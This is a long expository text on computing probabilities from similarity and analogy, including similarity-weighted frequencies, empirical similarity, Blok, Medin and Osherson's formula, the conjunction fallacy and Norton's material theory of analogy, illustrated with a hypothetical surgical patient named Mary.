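On Kyburg's theory, Mary's probability jumped when two more of the past successes belonged to women over sixty, because each group of patients either counts or doesn't. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, instead let every past patient count in proportion to their similarity to the new one. Let x stand for the new patient's measurements, such as age and blood pressure, and xⱼ for those of past patient j. The similarity function s(xⱼ, x) gives a positive number, and

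P(outcome) = Σ s(xⱼ, x) over past patients with that outcome / Σ s(xⱼ, x) over all past patients

Mary's records contain 5 patients who match her (3 successes), 35 other women over sixty (29 successes) and 160 other patients (148 successes). The table shows her probability of success for four choices of similarity.

| Similarity of the 5 | Similarity of the 35 | Similarity of the 160 | Probability of success |
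|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The second row comes from (3 + 0.5 × 29 + 0.1 × 148) / (5 + 0.5 × 35 + 0.1 × 160) = 32.3/38.5, or about 0.84. Constant similarity gives the overall frequency, and counting only exact matches gives the frequency in the narrowest reference class. The formula also covers the cases between these two, and the estimate changes gradually from one to the other. If two more of the successes had been among the 35 women instead of the 160 other patients, the estimate would have been 0.86.

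### The axioms behind the formula

Billot and colleagues derive the formula from two axioms about how a physician's probabilities depend on the records. One of them, invariance, requires that the order of the records not affect the prediction. Invariance is weaker than exchangeability, since even the rule that shared orange balls with red satisfied it. If recent cases should count for more, the date can be one of the measurements.

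The concatenation axiom concerns combining two sets of records. If one set gives the probabilities p and the other gives q, the combined set must give

λp + (1 − λ)q

for some λ strictly between 0 and 1. Gilboa and colleagues defend this kind of axiom with a second opinion. Suppose two doctors reason in the same way but have different records, and both tell Mary that success is more likely than failure. She would probably feel reassured, and wouldn't ask them to pool their files in case the answer changed.

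The theorem says that a physician whose probabilities don't all lie on one line satisfies both axioms if and only if

p(D) = Σ s(c) p̂(c) / Σ s(c)

where D is the set of records, the sums run over the cases c in D, and p̂(c) gives the probabilities the physician would assign on the basis of c alone. The values of p̂ are unique, and those of s are unique except that one may multiply them all by the same positive number. Two further assumptions turn this into the original formula. An outcome that never occurs in the records must have probability 0, and renaming the outcomes throughout the records must rename the probabilities in the same way.

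The condition about a line is easiest to see with three outcomes: full recovery, partial recovery and death. Their probabilities add up to 1, so they can be plotted as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one outcome. Suppose patient A recovered fully, B recovered partially and C died, and from these three records the physician gives Mary probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula gives the same probabilities only if A, B and C's similarities to Mary are in the ratio 5:3:2.

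If C's record is removed, concatenation requires the probabilities based on A and B to be a point on the side of the triangle between full and partial recovery. The line from that point to C's corner must also pass through (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Only (0.625, 0.375, 0) meets both requirements, and the formula gives the same point for weights of 5 and 3. The physician couldn't choose 0.5 and 0.5 instead, because adding C's record would then leave full and partial recovery equally probable.

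The proof repeats this step, using crossing lines to divide the triangle into smaller and smaller ones. The physician's probabilities must agree with the formula at every corner of these triangles. Any other combination of A, B and C lies inside triangles that shrink to a point, so the formula must hold there too. Billot and colleagues then extend the result to more kinds of case by showing that the weights from overlapping groups of three are consistent.

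If all the probabilities lie on a line, there are no crossing points to use. This is always the case with two outcomes, and the theorem is then false. Suppose a physician who has seen a successes and b failures among identical patients gives success a probability of a²/(a² + b²). Pooling two sets of records produces a ratio of successes to failures between the original two ratios (or equal to them if they are the same), so this rule satisfies both axioms. It gives 0.5 after one success and one failure, which would require equal weights. But after two successes and one failure it gives 0.8, while equal weights would give 0.67.

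Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, therefore use different axioms for two outcomes. Their predictor ranks numerical estimates by plausibility. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and if the predictor ranks one estimate above another given either of two sets of records, it must do the same given the combined set. Enough copies of one set of records must outweigh any other set. When all the past cases have the same measurements, the predictor must rank estimates by their closeness to the simple average. This last axiom excludes the rule with the squares, since the simple average of two successes and one failure is 2/3.

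Under these axioms, the best estimate is the similarity-weighted average of the observed outcomes. The proof shows that each case in effect adds a penalty to an estimate, equal to the squared distance between the estimate and the case's observed outcome, multiplied by the case's similarity. The weighted average has the smallest total penalty.

The 2005 proof also had a gap. It compares the weights of two cases using a third that doesn't lie on a line with them, and there is no such third case if the two give the same probabilities. This happens constantly in the original formula, because any two patients who recovered fully correspond to the same corner of the triangle. Wang (2019) strengthened the theorem to cover cases that give the same probabilities, in a comment with the same title as the original article, *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*.

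### Estimating similarity from the records

Neither theorem selects a similarity function. Gilboa and colleagues propose to estimate one from the same records that supply the frequencies. They assume that similarity decreases exponentially with distance:

s = e^(−d), where d = √(w₁(x₁ − x₁′)² + … + wₘ(xₘ − xₘ′)²)

Here x₁ to xₘ are one patient's measurements and x₁′ to xₘ′ are another's. The weights w₁ to wₘ determine how much each characteristic matters, and a characteristic with weight 0 is ignored. One chooses the weights that give the smallest total squared error when predicting each patient's outcome from all the other patients.

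Suppose the records contain four patients.

| Patient | Blood pressure | Age | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | under sixty | success |
| B | 130 | over sixty | success |
| C | 150 | under sixty | failure |
| D | 160 | over sixty | failure |

Let 10 points of blood pressure be one unit of distance, and let a difference in age group also be one unit. If pressure has weight 1 and age has weight 0, B's similarity is e^(−1) = 0.368 to A, e^(−2) = 0.135 to C, and e^(−3) = 0.050 to D. The prediction for B is 0.368/0.553, or 0.67. Since B's operation succeeded, the squared error is 0.33², or 0.11. The next table shows the total error for all four patients and the resulting prediction for Mary, who is over sixty and has a blood pressure of 145.

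| Weight of pressure | Weight of age | Total squared error | Mary's probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.48 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 |

Ignoring age fits the records better, and this can be found without asking a physician whether age is relevant. But the error keeps falling as the weight given to pressure rises, and Mary's probability approaches 0, the outcome of her nearest neighbour, C. Four patients are too few to justify so much confidence.

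Argenziano and Gilboa (2019), in *Second-Order Induction in Prediction Problems*, use four cases with the same spacing to show that a best weight may not exist. For any finite weight, a larger one gives a smaller error, but at an infinite weight no patient resembles any other, so the formula has nothing to average. They therefore accept any weights whose error is within a small margin of the lowest level it can approach. They also add a small penalty for each characteristic used, because people tend to prefer simpler explanations and may find many variables hard to handle.

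*Empirical Similarity* also develops significance tests for the weights. The tests assume a model in which each outcome depends on a similarity-weighted average of earlier outcomes and on chance. In *Asymptotic Theory for Empirical Similarity Models*, Lieberman (2010) proved for numerical outcomes that the estimated weights converge to the true ones if the model is correct. The model is plausible for house prices, since sellers look at what similar houses have fetched. It is less plausible for operations, because one patient's recovery doesn't usually cause another's. The formula can still help predict the outcomes of operations, but the tests are less well justified there.

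### Where weighted averages fail

After a single success, the formula gives every future patient a success probability of 1, however little they resemble the first. Billot and colleagues concede that this is extreme and say they intend the formula for large databases. Carnap's rule has the same problem when λ approaches 0, and his solution was to add imaginary observations.

That solution conflicts with the concatenation axiom. With two outcomes and λ = 2, Carnap's rule gives 2/3 after one success and 3/4 after two. Two physicians who had each seen one success would both estimate 2/3, but after pooling their records they would estimate 3/4, whereas the axiom requires the estimate to stay at 2/3. If Mary wanted the operation only if its probability of success was above 0.7, she would refuse it on either physician's estimate but accept it on their pooled one.

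This seems reasonable, because each physician was cautious only for lack of evidence. The argument from a second opinion supports only the weaker principle that if both physicians think success more likely than failure, they should still think so after pooling their records. Carnap's rule satisfies that principle.

The formula also can't extrapolate trends. Gilboa and colleagues imagine many cases at each of four values of x, with an event occurring in 10 per cent of the cases at x = 1, 20 per cent at x = 2, and so on up to 40 per cent at x = 4. The obvious prediction for x = 5 is 50 per cent, but a weighted average of these figures can't exceed 40 per cent, whatever the weights. If the risk of an operation rises steadily with age, the formula will therefore underestimate the risk for a patient older than anyone in the records.

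The combination axiom in *Empirical Similarity* causes this failure. Suppose the outcome was 1 at x = 1, 2 at x = 2, and so on up to 5 at x = 5. Each case on its own makes 5 a better prediction than 6 for x = 6, so the axiom requires the five cases together to do the same. But the cases lie on a straight line that gives 6 at x = 6. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that each case might also support general rules that it fits, but this would require limiting which rules are allowed, since some rule will fit any set of records perfectly.

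Reasoning through a general theory can violate the axiom even without a trend. Suppose one record of a coin shows only heads and another, equally long, shows only tails. Someone who estimates the coin's bias from either record alone will give probability 0 to the next two tosses being different. The combined record suggests a fair coin, which would make that probability 1/2.

Gilboa and colleagues think the most serious limit is that cases can affect each other. Their example is the probability of a war in the Middle East over the next year. Past wars are evidence, but they also changed the situation, since governments learned from them and achieved some of their aims. Counting them is therefore misleading, however well one measures their similarity to the present. Mary can usually treat other patients' operations as independent of her own, though perhaps not if her surgeon has just failed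 in one and faces a lawsuit over it. Gilboa and colleagues know of no method that gives objective probabilities when the causal links between cases are complex.

### When the records change the similarity function

With a fixed similarity function, patients unlike Mary keep their influence however many direct records there are. The same was true of Huttegger's rule, which becomes the same formula when its prior weights are 0. In the earlier example of two equal groups, with success rates of 20 per cent for high blood pressure and 80 per cent for normal pressure, a fixed similarity of 0.5 keeps Mary's probability at 0.4, as β = 0.5 did.

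Estimating the similarity solves this problem. The next table gives the similarity value that minimises the squared error of predicting each patient from the others.

| Patients in each group | Best similarity between groups | Mary's probability, best similarity | Mary's probability, similarity fixed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.024 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

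If the two groups had the same success rate, the best similarity would be 1, and the physician would pool them. Estimating the similarity therefore lets the influence of similar cases fade when their success rates differ, as Spohn wanted, and keeps that influence when the rates match and it does no harm.

But the table also violates the concatenation axiom. Two hospitals with ten patients in each group would both give Mary a probability of 0.23, but their combined records would give 0.21. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that they justify the weighted average by an axiom of this kind and then recommend a way of choosing the weights that violates it.

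The violation can be much larger. *Second-Order Induction* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) studies a simpler version in which each characteristic counts either fully or not at all. Suppose two hospitals have the following records.

| Patients | Successes, hospital 1 | Successes, hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Over sixty, normal pressure | 0 of 10 | no patients |
| Under sixty, high pressure | 10 of 10 | no patients |
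| Under sixty, normal pressure | 1 of 1 | 0 of 10 |

In hospital 1, age predicts every outcome correctly. Pressure does slightly worse, with a total squared error of 1.1, because one patient with normal pressure had a successful operation. The physician there uses age and gives Mary a probability of success of 0, since every operation on a patient over sixty failed. All the operations in hospital 2 failed, so its physician also gives her 0. But in the combined records, age gives a total error of 5.8 and pressure only 1.05. The physicians should now compare Mary with the ten patients who had high pressure, whose operations all succeeded, and the formula gives her a probability of 1.

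Certainty is too strong here, as it was after one success, but the change of direction is sensible. The second hospital's failures show that being under sixty isn't enough for success, which makes pressure the better explanation. A physician who obeyed the axiom would have to ignore this discovery. *Learning What is Similar* gives a political example of how a single case can change which earlier cases seem similar. After Barack Obama's election, people looking at past elections might conclude that a candidate's race was less useful for predicting the result than they had thought.

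One reply is to separate the two kinds of learning in time. Gilboa and colleagues suggest updating the similarity function only at certain moments, so that the axiom holds in between, but they call this solution "rather awkward". Argenziano and Gilboa likewise argue that people make predictions constantly but rarely revise their sense of similarity, so the axioms hold approximately. This is a believable description of how people think, but it doesn't justify the revisions, and when the two hospitals pool their records, the revision determines the answer.

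O'Callaghan's *Second-order Inductive Inference* (2019) gives axioms for a predictor who ranks outcomes by plausibility. It keeps the combination axiom and adds one called prudence. Roughly, prudence says that predictors should check in advance that an unfamiliar kind of case wouldn't force them into circular rankings, such as full recovery above partial recovery, partial recovery above death, and death above full recovery. Together, the axioms imply that an outcome's plausibility is the sum of the support it gets from each case. An earlier theorem by Gilboa and Schmeidler assumed that different selections of the cases could produce all 24 rankings of any four outcomes. O'Callaghan requires less varied experience, enough to produce only three of the six possible rankings of any three outcomes.

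O'Callaghan applies this approach to a counterexample from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A woman chose one restaurant over another, which suggests that a man would do the same. Other records don't cover these two restaurants but show that the man and the woman consistently disagree, so the combined evidence suggests that he would choose the other restaurant. O'Callaghan answers that the first record left out something pivotal, and that a more detailed description of the cases could preserve the axiom. This may work for the restaurant example, but it doesn't work for the hospital example, because the combined analysis there uses only age, pressure and outcome, all of which were in the files from the start.

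A better defence is to judge the method by how well it predicts. Argenziano and Gilboa proved that, with enough cases, suitably large weights make the error as small as one likes with high probability. The proof assumes that a numerical outcome is a continuous function of a fixed set of characteristics, and that the cases are independent and cover the whole range of those characteristics. If the penalty per characteristic is low enough, near-optimal weights also identify exactly the characteristics that matter. The 2018 version contains a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes.

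None of this depends on the concatenation axiom. In Argenziano and Gilboa's example, whether water will boil depends on a few conditions that anyone can vary in repeated experiments. Mary's physician has fewer cases and many more characteristics to consider, so very different similarity functions may fit the records equally well.

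## Computing a probability from one known case and a degree of similarity

After a single success, the similarity-weighted average makes success certain for every later patient. Blok, Medin and Osherson (2002), in *Probability from similarity*, avoid this by starting with the probabilities a person already holds and using similarity to decide how much one new fact should change them. Their examples mostly concern kinds of thing, such as the probability that pigs have three-colour vision, given that hogs do.

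### The formula

Let Qa be the statement that the reference case a has property Q, and Qc the statement that the target case c has it. The formula uses the prior probabilities of both statements and a number, sim, that measures how similar a and c are. The value of sim ranges from 0 to 1, and is 1 only when a thing is compared with itself.

Pr(Qc given Qa) = Pr(Qc)^α, where α = ((1 − sim)/(1 + sim))^(1 − Pr(Qa))

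Blok and colleagues chose it to meet these conditions:

- The result lies between 0 and 1.
- It approaches 1 as the similarity approaches 1, and Pr(Qc) as the similarity approaches 0.
- It approaches Pr(Qc) as Pr(Qa) approaches 1, because a fact everyone expected teaches nothing. Newborn elephants weigh at least an ounce, but that is no evidence that newborn rats do.
- Other things being equal, it is higher when Qa was less probable.
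- It approaches 1 or 0 when Pr(Qc) does.

Suppose that, before opening patient A's file, Mary's physician gives A's operation a 0.4 probability of success and Mary's a 0.3 probability. The file shows that A's operation succeeded. If the similarity is 0.6, the fraction is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, so α is 0.25^0.6, or about 0.435. Mary's probability is then 0.3^0.435, or about 0.59.

Blok and colleagues call this the simplest suitable formula that occurred to them, and acknowledge that others would also meet the conditions. One of these is even simpler and replaces the fraction with 1 − sim.

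| Similarity of A to Mary | Original formula | With 1 − sim instead of the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

A physician who accepts every condition on the list therefore still has no reason to tell Mary 0.59 rather than 0.50.

The condition about near-identical cases suits pigs and hogs, since closely related animals usually share their kind of vision, but not outcomes that depend on chance. If two nearly identical fair coins have a similarity of 0.99 and one lands heads, the formula raises the probability of heads on the other from 0.5 to 0.95.

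Blok and colleagues would answer that only features relevant to Q should count towards the similarity, and nothing that the coins share is relevant to how they land. That is right about coins, but it means that the user must know whether one outcome is a guide to the other before applying the formula. The user must also know whether the first outcome makes the second more or less likely. If Dell's sales rise next year, a rival computer maker's sales will probably rise too, but if Dell's market share rises, the rival's will more likely fall. The companies are equally similar in both cases. For market share, Blok and colleagues would use a different formula, which lowers the probability.

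When there are two known successes, the formula mixes the higher of the probabilities they would give separately with the probability they would give as independent reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose patients A and B each have a prior of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.6 to Mary. Either success alone gives her 0.59, and treating them as independent reasons gives 1 − 0.41², or 0.83. The mixture is 0.62 if A and B have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and 0.69 if it is 0.2. This fits Keynes's view that more varied evidence is better. But extra variety soon stops making a difference. In this example, the mixture is 0.69 for any similarity between A and B from 0 to 0.6.

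### Conflicts with the laws of probability

The probability that both A's and Mary's operations succeed should be the same whichever operation we start with, but the formula gives two different values. Starting with A, it is 0.4 × 0.592, or about 0.237. Starting with Mary, the formula gives A a probability of 0.707 if hers succeeds, so the probability that both succeed is 0.3 × 0.707, or about 0.212.

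There is a companion formula for a failure:

Pr(Qc given not-Qa) = 1 − (1 − Pr(Qc))^α, where α = ((1 − sim)/(1 + sim))^Pr(Qa)

If A's operation failed, this gives Mary a probability of 0.185. Before opening the file, the physician should therefore expect Mary's probability after reading it to average 0.4 × 0.592 + 0.6 × 0.185, or about 0.35. But the physician's current probability for Mary is 0.3.

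At a similarity of 0.9 the conflict is worse. The probability that both succeed is then 0.4 × 0.814, or 0.326, which is higher than the 0.3 for Mary's success alone. With these priors, no coherent probability for Mary given A's success can exceed 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, yet the formula must approach 1 as the similarity does. A defender could object that two nearly identical cases should have had nearly equal priors. Equal priors do make the two calculations of the joint probability agree, but they don't generally remove the conflict with the companion formula.

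Blok and colleagues knew that their estimates could clash with a person's other probabilities. In their example, someone gives p, q and r together a probability of 0.5, gives q alone 0.8, and then uses similarity to give p a probability of 0.6 if q is true. The probability of p and q together is then 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 given to p, q and r together. They propose that people first derive each estimate from similarity without regard to the others, and then run an algorithm that changes the whole collection as little as possible to make it coherent.

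For example, the physician might keep the priors of 0.4 and 0.3 and change the two conditional probabilities so that the sum of the squared changes is as small as possible. Mary's 0.592 would become 0.55, A's 0.707 would become 0.74, and both calculations would give 0.221. A physician who trusted the similarity more than the priors would change the priors instead. Both repairs make the figures consistent, but they use no new evidence about operations, so they can't show that 0.55 is a better estimate than 0.59.

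Osherson later worked with a rule that is coherent for any two cases. With priors of 0.4 and 0.3, the probability of two successes must lie between 0 and 0.3. The rule uses the similarity as the position within that range, so a similarity of 0.6 gives a joint probability of 0.18, and dividing by the known case's prior of 0.4 gives Mary a probability of 0.45. However, a completely dissimilar case no longer leaves her probability at 0.3. A similarity of 0 reduces it to 0, and only a similarity of 0.4 leaves it unchanged.

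### Tests on students

Blok and colleagues tested their formulas on students at Northwestern University. The students estimated how similar certain colleges were and how probable it was that each college's graduates earned more than a certain amount in their first job. They also estimated how probable this claim was for one college if it was true or false of others. The first experiment used Harvard, Yale and three state universities. The other two used Harvard, Harvard Divinity School, Texas Technical Institute and Texas Bible College.

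| Students | Conditional probabilities predicted | Correlation with the students' average answers |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 80 | 0.93 |
| 41 | 24 | 0.95 |
| 47 | 96 | 0.91 |

In the first experiment, the 80 predictions used only 15 average judgements of similarity and prior probability. For the 20 questions with one known fact, the correlation was 0.99.

The three psychologists published further results in 2007. People evidently do give more weight to unexpected facts. Students first put the probability that Oklahoma State's graduates are well paid at 0.34. When they learned that Arkansas State's graduates are well paid, which surprised them, they raised it to 0.71, close to the formula's 0.73. When they instead learned this about Harvard's graduates, which did not surprise them, they raised it only to 0.38, and the formula gave 0.36.

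How much of the success was due to similarity is less clear. For the five colleges in the first experiment, the full formula had a correlation of 0.97, and a version without similarity had 0.96. The psychologists got much better evidence that similarity matters when they used the set with the Divinity School, which resembles Harvard more than it resembles Texas Tech, although its graduates earn far less than Harvard's. For questions with one known fact, the full formula's correlation was 0.95, but without similarity it fell to 0.62. In a third experiment, 30 students judged whether mammals such as lions and rabbits had more than 20 chromosomes, or exactly 24, and the correlations were about 0.9.

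All these correlations use averages, which cancel out much of the variation between people. The formula describes a typical student much less well than it describes the group's average. When the psychologists compared it with individual students, the median correlation was 0.67 for the five colleges and 0.46 for the mammals.

Correlations also can't show that the estimates are correct. They measure how closely the formula's predictions match what students believed, not what graduates earned, so a formula that reproduced a shared prejudice about Texas Bible College would have a high correlation. The correlation also stays the same if every prediction is halved, although someone who bet on the halved figures would lose money.

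People may also call two things similar because they already expect what is true of one to be true of the other. In 2013, Osherson and colleagues tried to rule this out by measuring similarity from brain activity while people looked at pictures of mammals or fruit. A separate group of 64 students judged 320 conditional statements, such as that wolves have a certain share of their cortex in the frontal lobe if foxes do. With every similarity set to 0.5, the coherent rule's correlation with their judgements was 0.52 for mammals and 0.48 for fruit. Similarities from several brain regions gave higher correlations. But on one of the two measures, regions not expected to represent animals or fruit worked about as well as visual areas that were, so the scans may not have measured likeness between the concepts.

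### Judging probability by resemblance

Kahneman and Tversky (1972) proposed that people often predict the outcome that best represents their impression of a case, with little or no regard for how common that outcome is. They called this mental shortcut the representativeness heuristic. In their studies, both novices and people with relevant training ranked outcomes in the same order by likelihood as by representativeness.

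In *The Similarity Heuristic*, Read and Grushka-Cockayne imagine a birdwatcher who hears a song that might belong to a rare redshank or a common greenshank. Suppose the song is twice as likely to come from any given redshank as from any given greenshank, but there are nine greenshanks for every redshank. The odds of a redshank are then 2 to 9, so its probability is 0.18, even though the song sounds more like a redshank's. A birdwatcher who goes by the sound alone ignores the base rate, or how common each bird is.

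The formula for salaries doesn't have this fault, since it starts from the target's prior probability. The students didn't ignore their priors either. In the 2007 results for the five colleges, the priors alone had a correlation of 0.87 with the students' conditional probabilities. Having just stated their priors may have kept the students thinking about them, but the formula, using one group's priors and similarities, still had a correlation of 0.83 with another group's conditional probabilities.

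Resemblance can also lead people to make the conjunction error, which is to rate two things together as more probable than one of them alone. The formula produces the same error when it gives a probability of 0.326 to two successes and only 0.3 to Mary's success. In the best-known example of people making this error, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and social justice. She resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, and many people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. *From Similarity to Chance* (2007), a chapter by the same three psychologists, reports that independent ratings of similarity accurately predict the probabilities people give in problems like this.

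Critics replied that people may take "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested this on 1,032 people. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and compared the wording "bank tellers and feminists" with the clearer "bank tellers and are feminists". They also asked about James, a college dropout who came from a bohemian family and went to Asia to learn crafts.

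| | Single group | Both groups, "and" | Both groups, "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | bank tellers: 9.9 | and feminists: 18.8 | 19.6 |
| James | Republicans: 18.4 | and artists: 15.2 | 15.6 |

The clearer wording made no difference, so the ambiguity of "and" doesn't explain the answers about Linda. But there was no error about James, and Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on context. Each person answered only one version of each question, so no individual gave two inconsistent answers, even though the averages for Linda are inconsistent with each other.

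These studies don't show whether changing the similarity would change the judgement of probability. Galesic, Goode and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Using Tversky’s contrast model to investigate how features of similarity affect judgments*, with invented citizens of fifteenth-century Florence. In one pair, six adjectives described each person, and in the other only two did. Longer descriptions give people more similarities and more differences to find. When asked which pair was more likely to belong to the same family, 53 per cent chose the pair with longer descriptions. When asked which was less likely to, 65 per cent of another group chose that same pair. The two percentages should add up to 100, not 118. In a second experiment, replacing one person in a group of four changed which of the others people thought most likely to be a given person's cousin.

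If a physician relied on impressions like these, just reading longer files could make Mary seem both more and less likely to share an earlier patient's outcome.

### When resemblance is a good guide

Experiments of this kind often use unusual cases, chosen because resemblance and probability disagree. Read and Grushka-Cockayne wanted to know how often the two disagree in cases that aren't specially chosen. A computer generated random pairs of populations of coloured rectangles, picked one of each pair with probability 5/6 or 1/6, and drew a sample of 25 from it. Some of the 160 participants judged which population the sample resembled more, and others guessed which one it came from.

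| Way of choosing the population | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person's judgement of similarity | 86% |
| Average judgement of similarity | 92% |
| The population that makes the sample more likely | 94% |
| Bayes's theorem, with the 5/6 and 1/6 included | 97% |

Judging by resemblance did well because most samples clearly favoured one population. If one population is five times as common as the other, a sample that is 20 times as probable under the rarer population favours it at odds of 4 to 1. If the sample is only twice as probable under the rarer population, the odds are 5 to 2 against it. The heuristic is therefore reliable when the evidence is strong and the base rates are not too unequal.

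Knowing which population had the 5/6 chance didn't help participants. Those who knew were right 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 86.1 per cent for those who didn't. The information should have counted most when the sample looked equally like both populations, but the participants who knew it didn't use it more in those cases.

The experiment also favours resemblance because the computer drew every sample at random from one of the two populations, which makes a sample usually resemble its source. Mary's resemblance to an earlier patient has no such guarantee. Their ages and blood pressures may match while the outcome depends on something else.

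### Four cases in proportion

We can also ask whether two cases differ in the same way as two others. Prade and Richard (2026), in *From Numerical Proportions to Analogical Proportions Between Probabilities*, study analogical proportions, which have the form "a is to b as c is to d". The proportion holds for four descriptions if every property either changes from a to b in the same way as from c to d, or changes in neither pair. Suppose the physician has success rates for three groups and needs the rate for Mary's group.

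| | Age | Blood pressure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | under sixty | normal | 0.9 |
| b | over sixty | normal | 0.8 |
| c | under sixty | high | 0.6 |
| d (Mary) | over sixty | high | unknown |

The descriptions are in proportion because, within each pair, age changes and blood pressure stays the same. If the success rates are also in arithmetic proportion, then a − b = c − d, and Mary's probability is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.5.

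Such a figure doesn't always exist. With rates of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, Mary's would have to be −0.2. Prade and Richard prove that the fourth set of probabilities exists exactly when b + c − a lies between 0 and 1 for every outcome. The probabilities then add up to 1.

Ratios don't work as well. If a/b = c/d, Mary's probability of success is 0.8 × 0.6/0.9, or 0.53, but the same calculation for failure gives 0.2 × 0.4/0.1, or 0.8, and the two add up to 1.33. Prade and Richard also consider requiring both equal differences and equal ratios. For each outcome, this forces either a = b and c = d, or a = c and b = d. When the only outcomes are success and failure, either age or blood pressure must then make no difference. The physician could instead compare odds, the probability of success divided by that of failure. The probabilities of success and failure then add up to 1, but Mary's probability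 of success is 0.4 rather than the 0.5 given by equal differences.

Even when the fourth figure exists, the proportion among the descriptions doesn't guarantee it. The estimate of 0.5 is right only if being over sixty lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points at high blood pressure as well as at normal. If high pressure is especially dangerous for older patients, 0.5 is too high. Prade and Richard accept that the inference can fail, and checked how often it is roughly right in two large collections of data. They used 100,000 film ratings and a sample of 300,000 American traffic accidents, leaving out groups with too few records. Their measure of error is

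(1/2n) × Σ |(aᵢ − bᵢ) − (cᵢ − dᵢ)|

where n is the number of possible outcomes and the sum runs over all of them. The measure is 0 for an exact proportion, and they count anything up to 0.05 as a good result.

In their film ratings, men aged 25 to 34 were to women aged 25 to 34 as men aged 35 to 44 were to women aged 35 to 44, with an error of only 0.013. Comparing the severity of daytime and night-time accidents in the Eastern and Pacific time zones gave an error of 0.014, but comparing educators with executives in the same two age groups gave an error of 0.138. Prade and Richard conclude that the proportion tends to hold when the groups are large enough, and say they don't yet know why.

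The limit of 0.05 is generous because, with five possible ratings, it allows an estimate to assign a quarter of all ratings to the wrong score. A small error may also arise because men and women rate films in much the same way at every age. In that case, copying the older men's ratings would predict the older women's about as well, without using the younger groups.

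## The view that local facts, not a general measure, support an analogy

Prade and Richard found that four groups are often in proportion, but they don't know why. Several philosophers think that nobody should trust an analogy without such an explanation. They think an analogy supports a prediction only if something connects the properties the two cases share to the property being predicted, and that a measure of overall likeness can't replace that connection.

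In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed measuring the strength of an analogy by the proportion of known properties that two things share. If they agree in nine of ten, he thought, the second has any further property of the first with probability 0.9. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how counting shared properties can mislead. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms live on Mars. Mars is freezing today, like the lakes, but was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago. Because cold hinders life, this additional similarity weakens the argument, and the lakes are better evidence for life on the warmer, ancient Mars.

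### Hesse's causal condition

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Hesse sets out an analogy as a table with one column for each of the two things. The rows compare their properties, and each column shows how the properties of one thing depend on each other. Suppose someone infers that there are people on the moon from the fact that there are people on the earth. The inference is strong if the properties the two bodies share help to explain why people live on the earth, but weak if something peculiar to the moon, such as its lack of air, would prevent people from living there.

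The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her three conditions for an acceptable analogy:

- Some of the similarities must be between observable properties.
- In the reference case, the shared properties must be causally related to the property inferred, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that such a relation could hold in the target case.
- The target case must not be known to lack anything essential to the reference case's causal relations.

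For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. The quantity of a fluid is conserved as it flows, so the analogy failed Hesse's third condition when physicists discovered that heat is not conserved.

Hesse had calculated probabilities in her work on Carnap's system, but here she asks only whether an analogy makes one hypothesis more reasonable than another. Two of her conditions are also too strict. The first excludes analogies in mathematics, and the second seems to exclude a successful prediction by Benjamin Franklin. In 1749 he listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, a crooked path and the power to melt metals. Metal points attract electricity, so he predicted that they would attract lightning. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points. Hesse could answer that the twelve properties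 were evidence that lightning is electricity, and that if it is, its attraction to points needs no separate explanation.

### Norton's material theory

According to the philosopher John Norton's *Analogy* (2011), all good analogies depend, roughly, on a particular fact that covers both cases, which he calls the fact of analogy. Investigators first discover or conjecture this fact. The fact and what they know about the target case then justify the prediction. Norton calls this a material theory because the justification comes from the subject matter and not from the form of the argument.

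Norton's main example is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon, published in 1610. A textbook might argue that because the earth has mountains and the moon resembles the earth in its patterns of light and dark, the moon has mountains too. Norton points out in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* that an argument of the same form would also conclude that the moon has ski resorts.

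Galileo's reasoning was more specific. Through his telescope he saw bright points in the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew and then merged with the lit part. On the earth, the rising sun likewise lights the peaks before the plains. Galileo concluded that the moving dark patches on the moon were shadows formed by straight rays of sunlight, and this is the fact of analogy.

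The rest is geometry. A ray that just grazes the moon at the edge of the lit part continues in a straight line to the peak. Some peaks lit up at more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter from that edge, which is a tenth of its radius r. The ray and the radius meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the height of such a peak is at least

√(r² + (r/10)²) − r, or about 0.005r

If r is 1,000 miles, that is about 5 miles. Galileo put the highest mountain at four miles, which Norton says compares well with modern figures.

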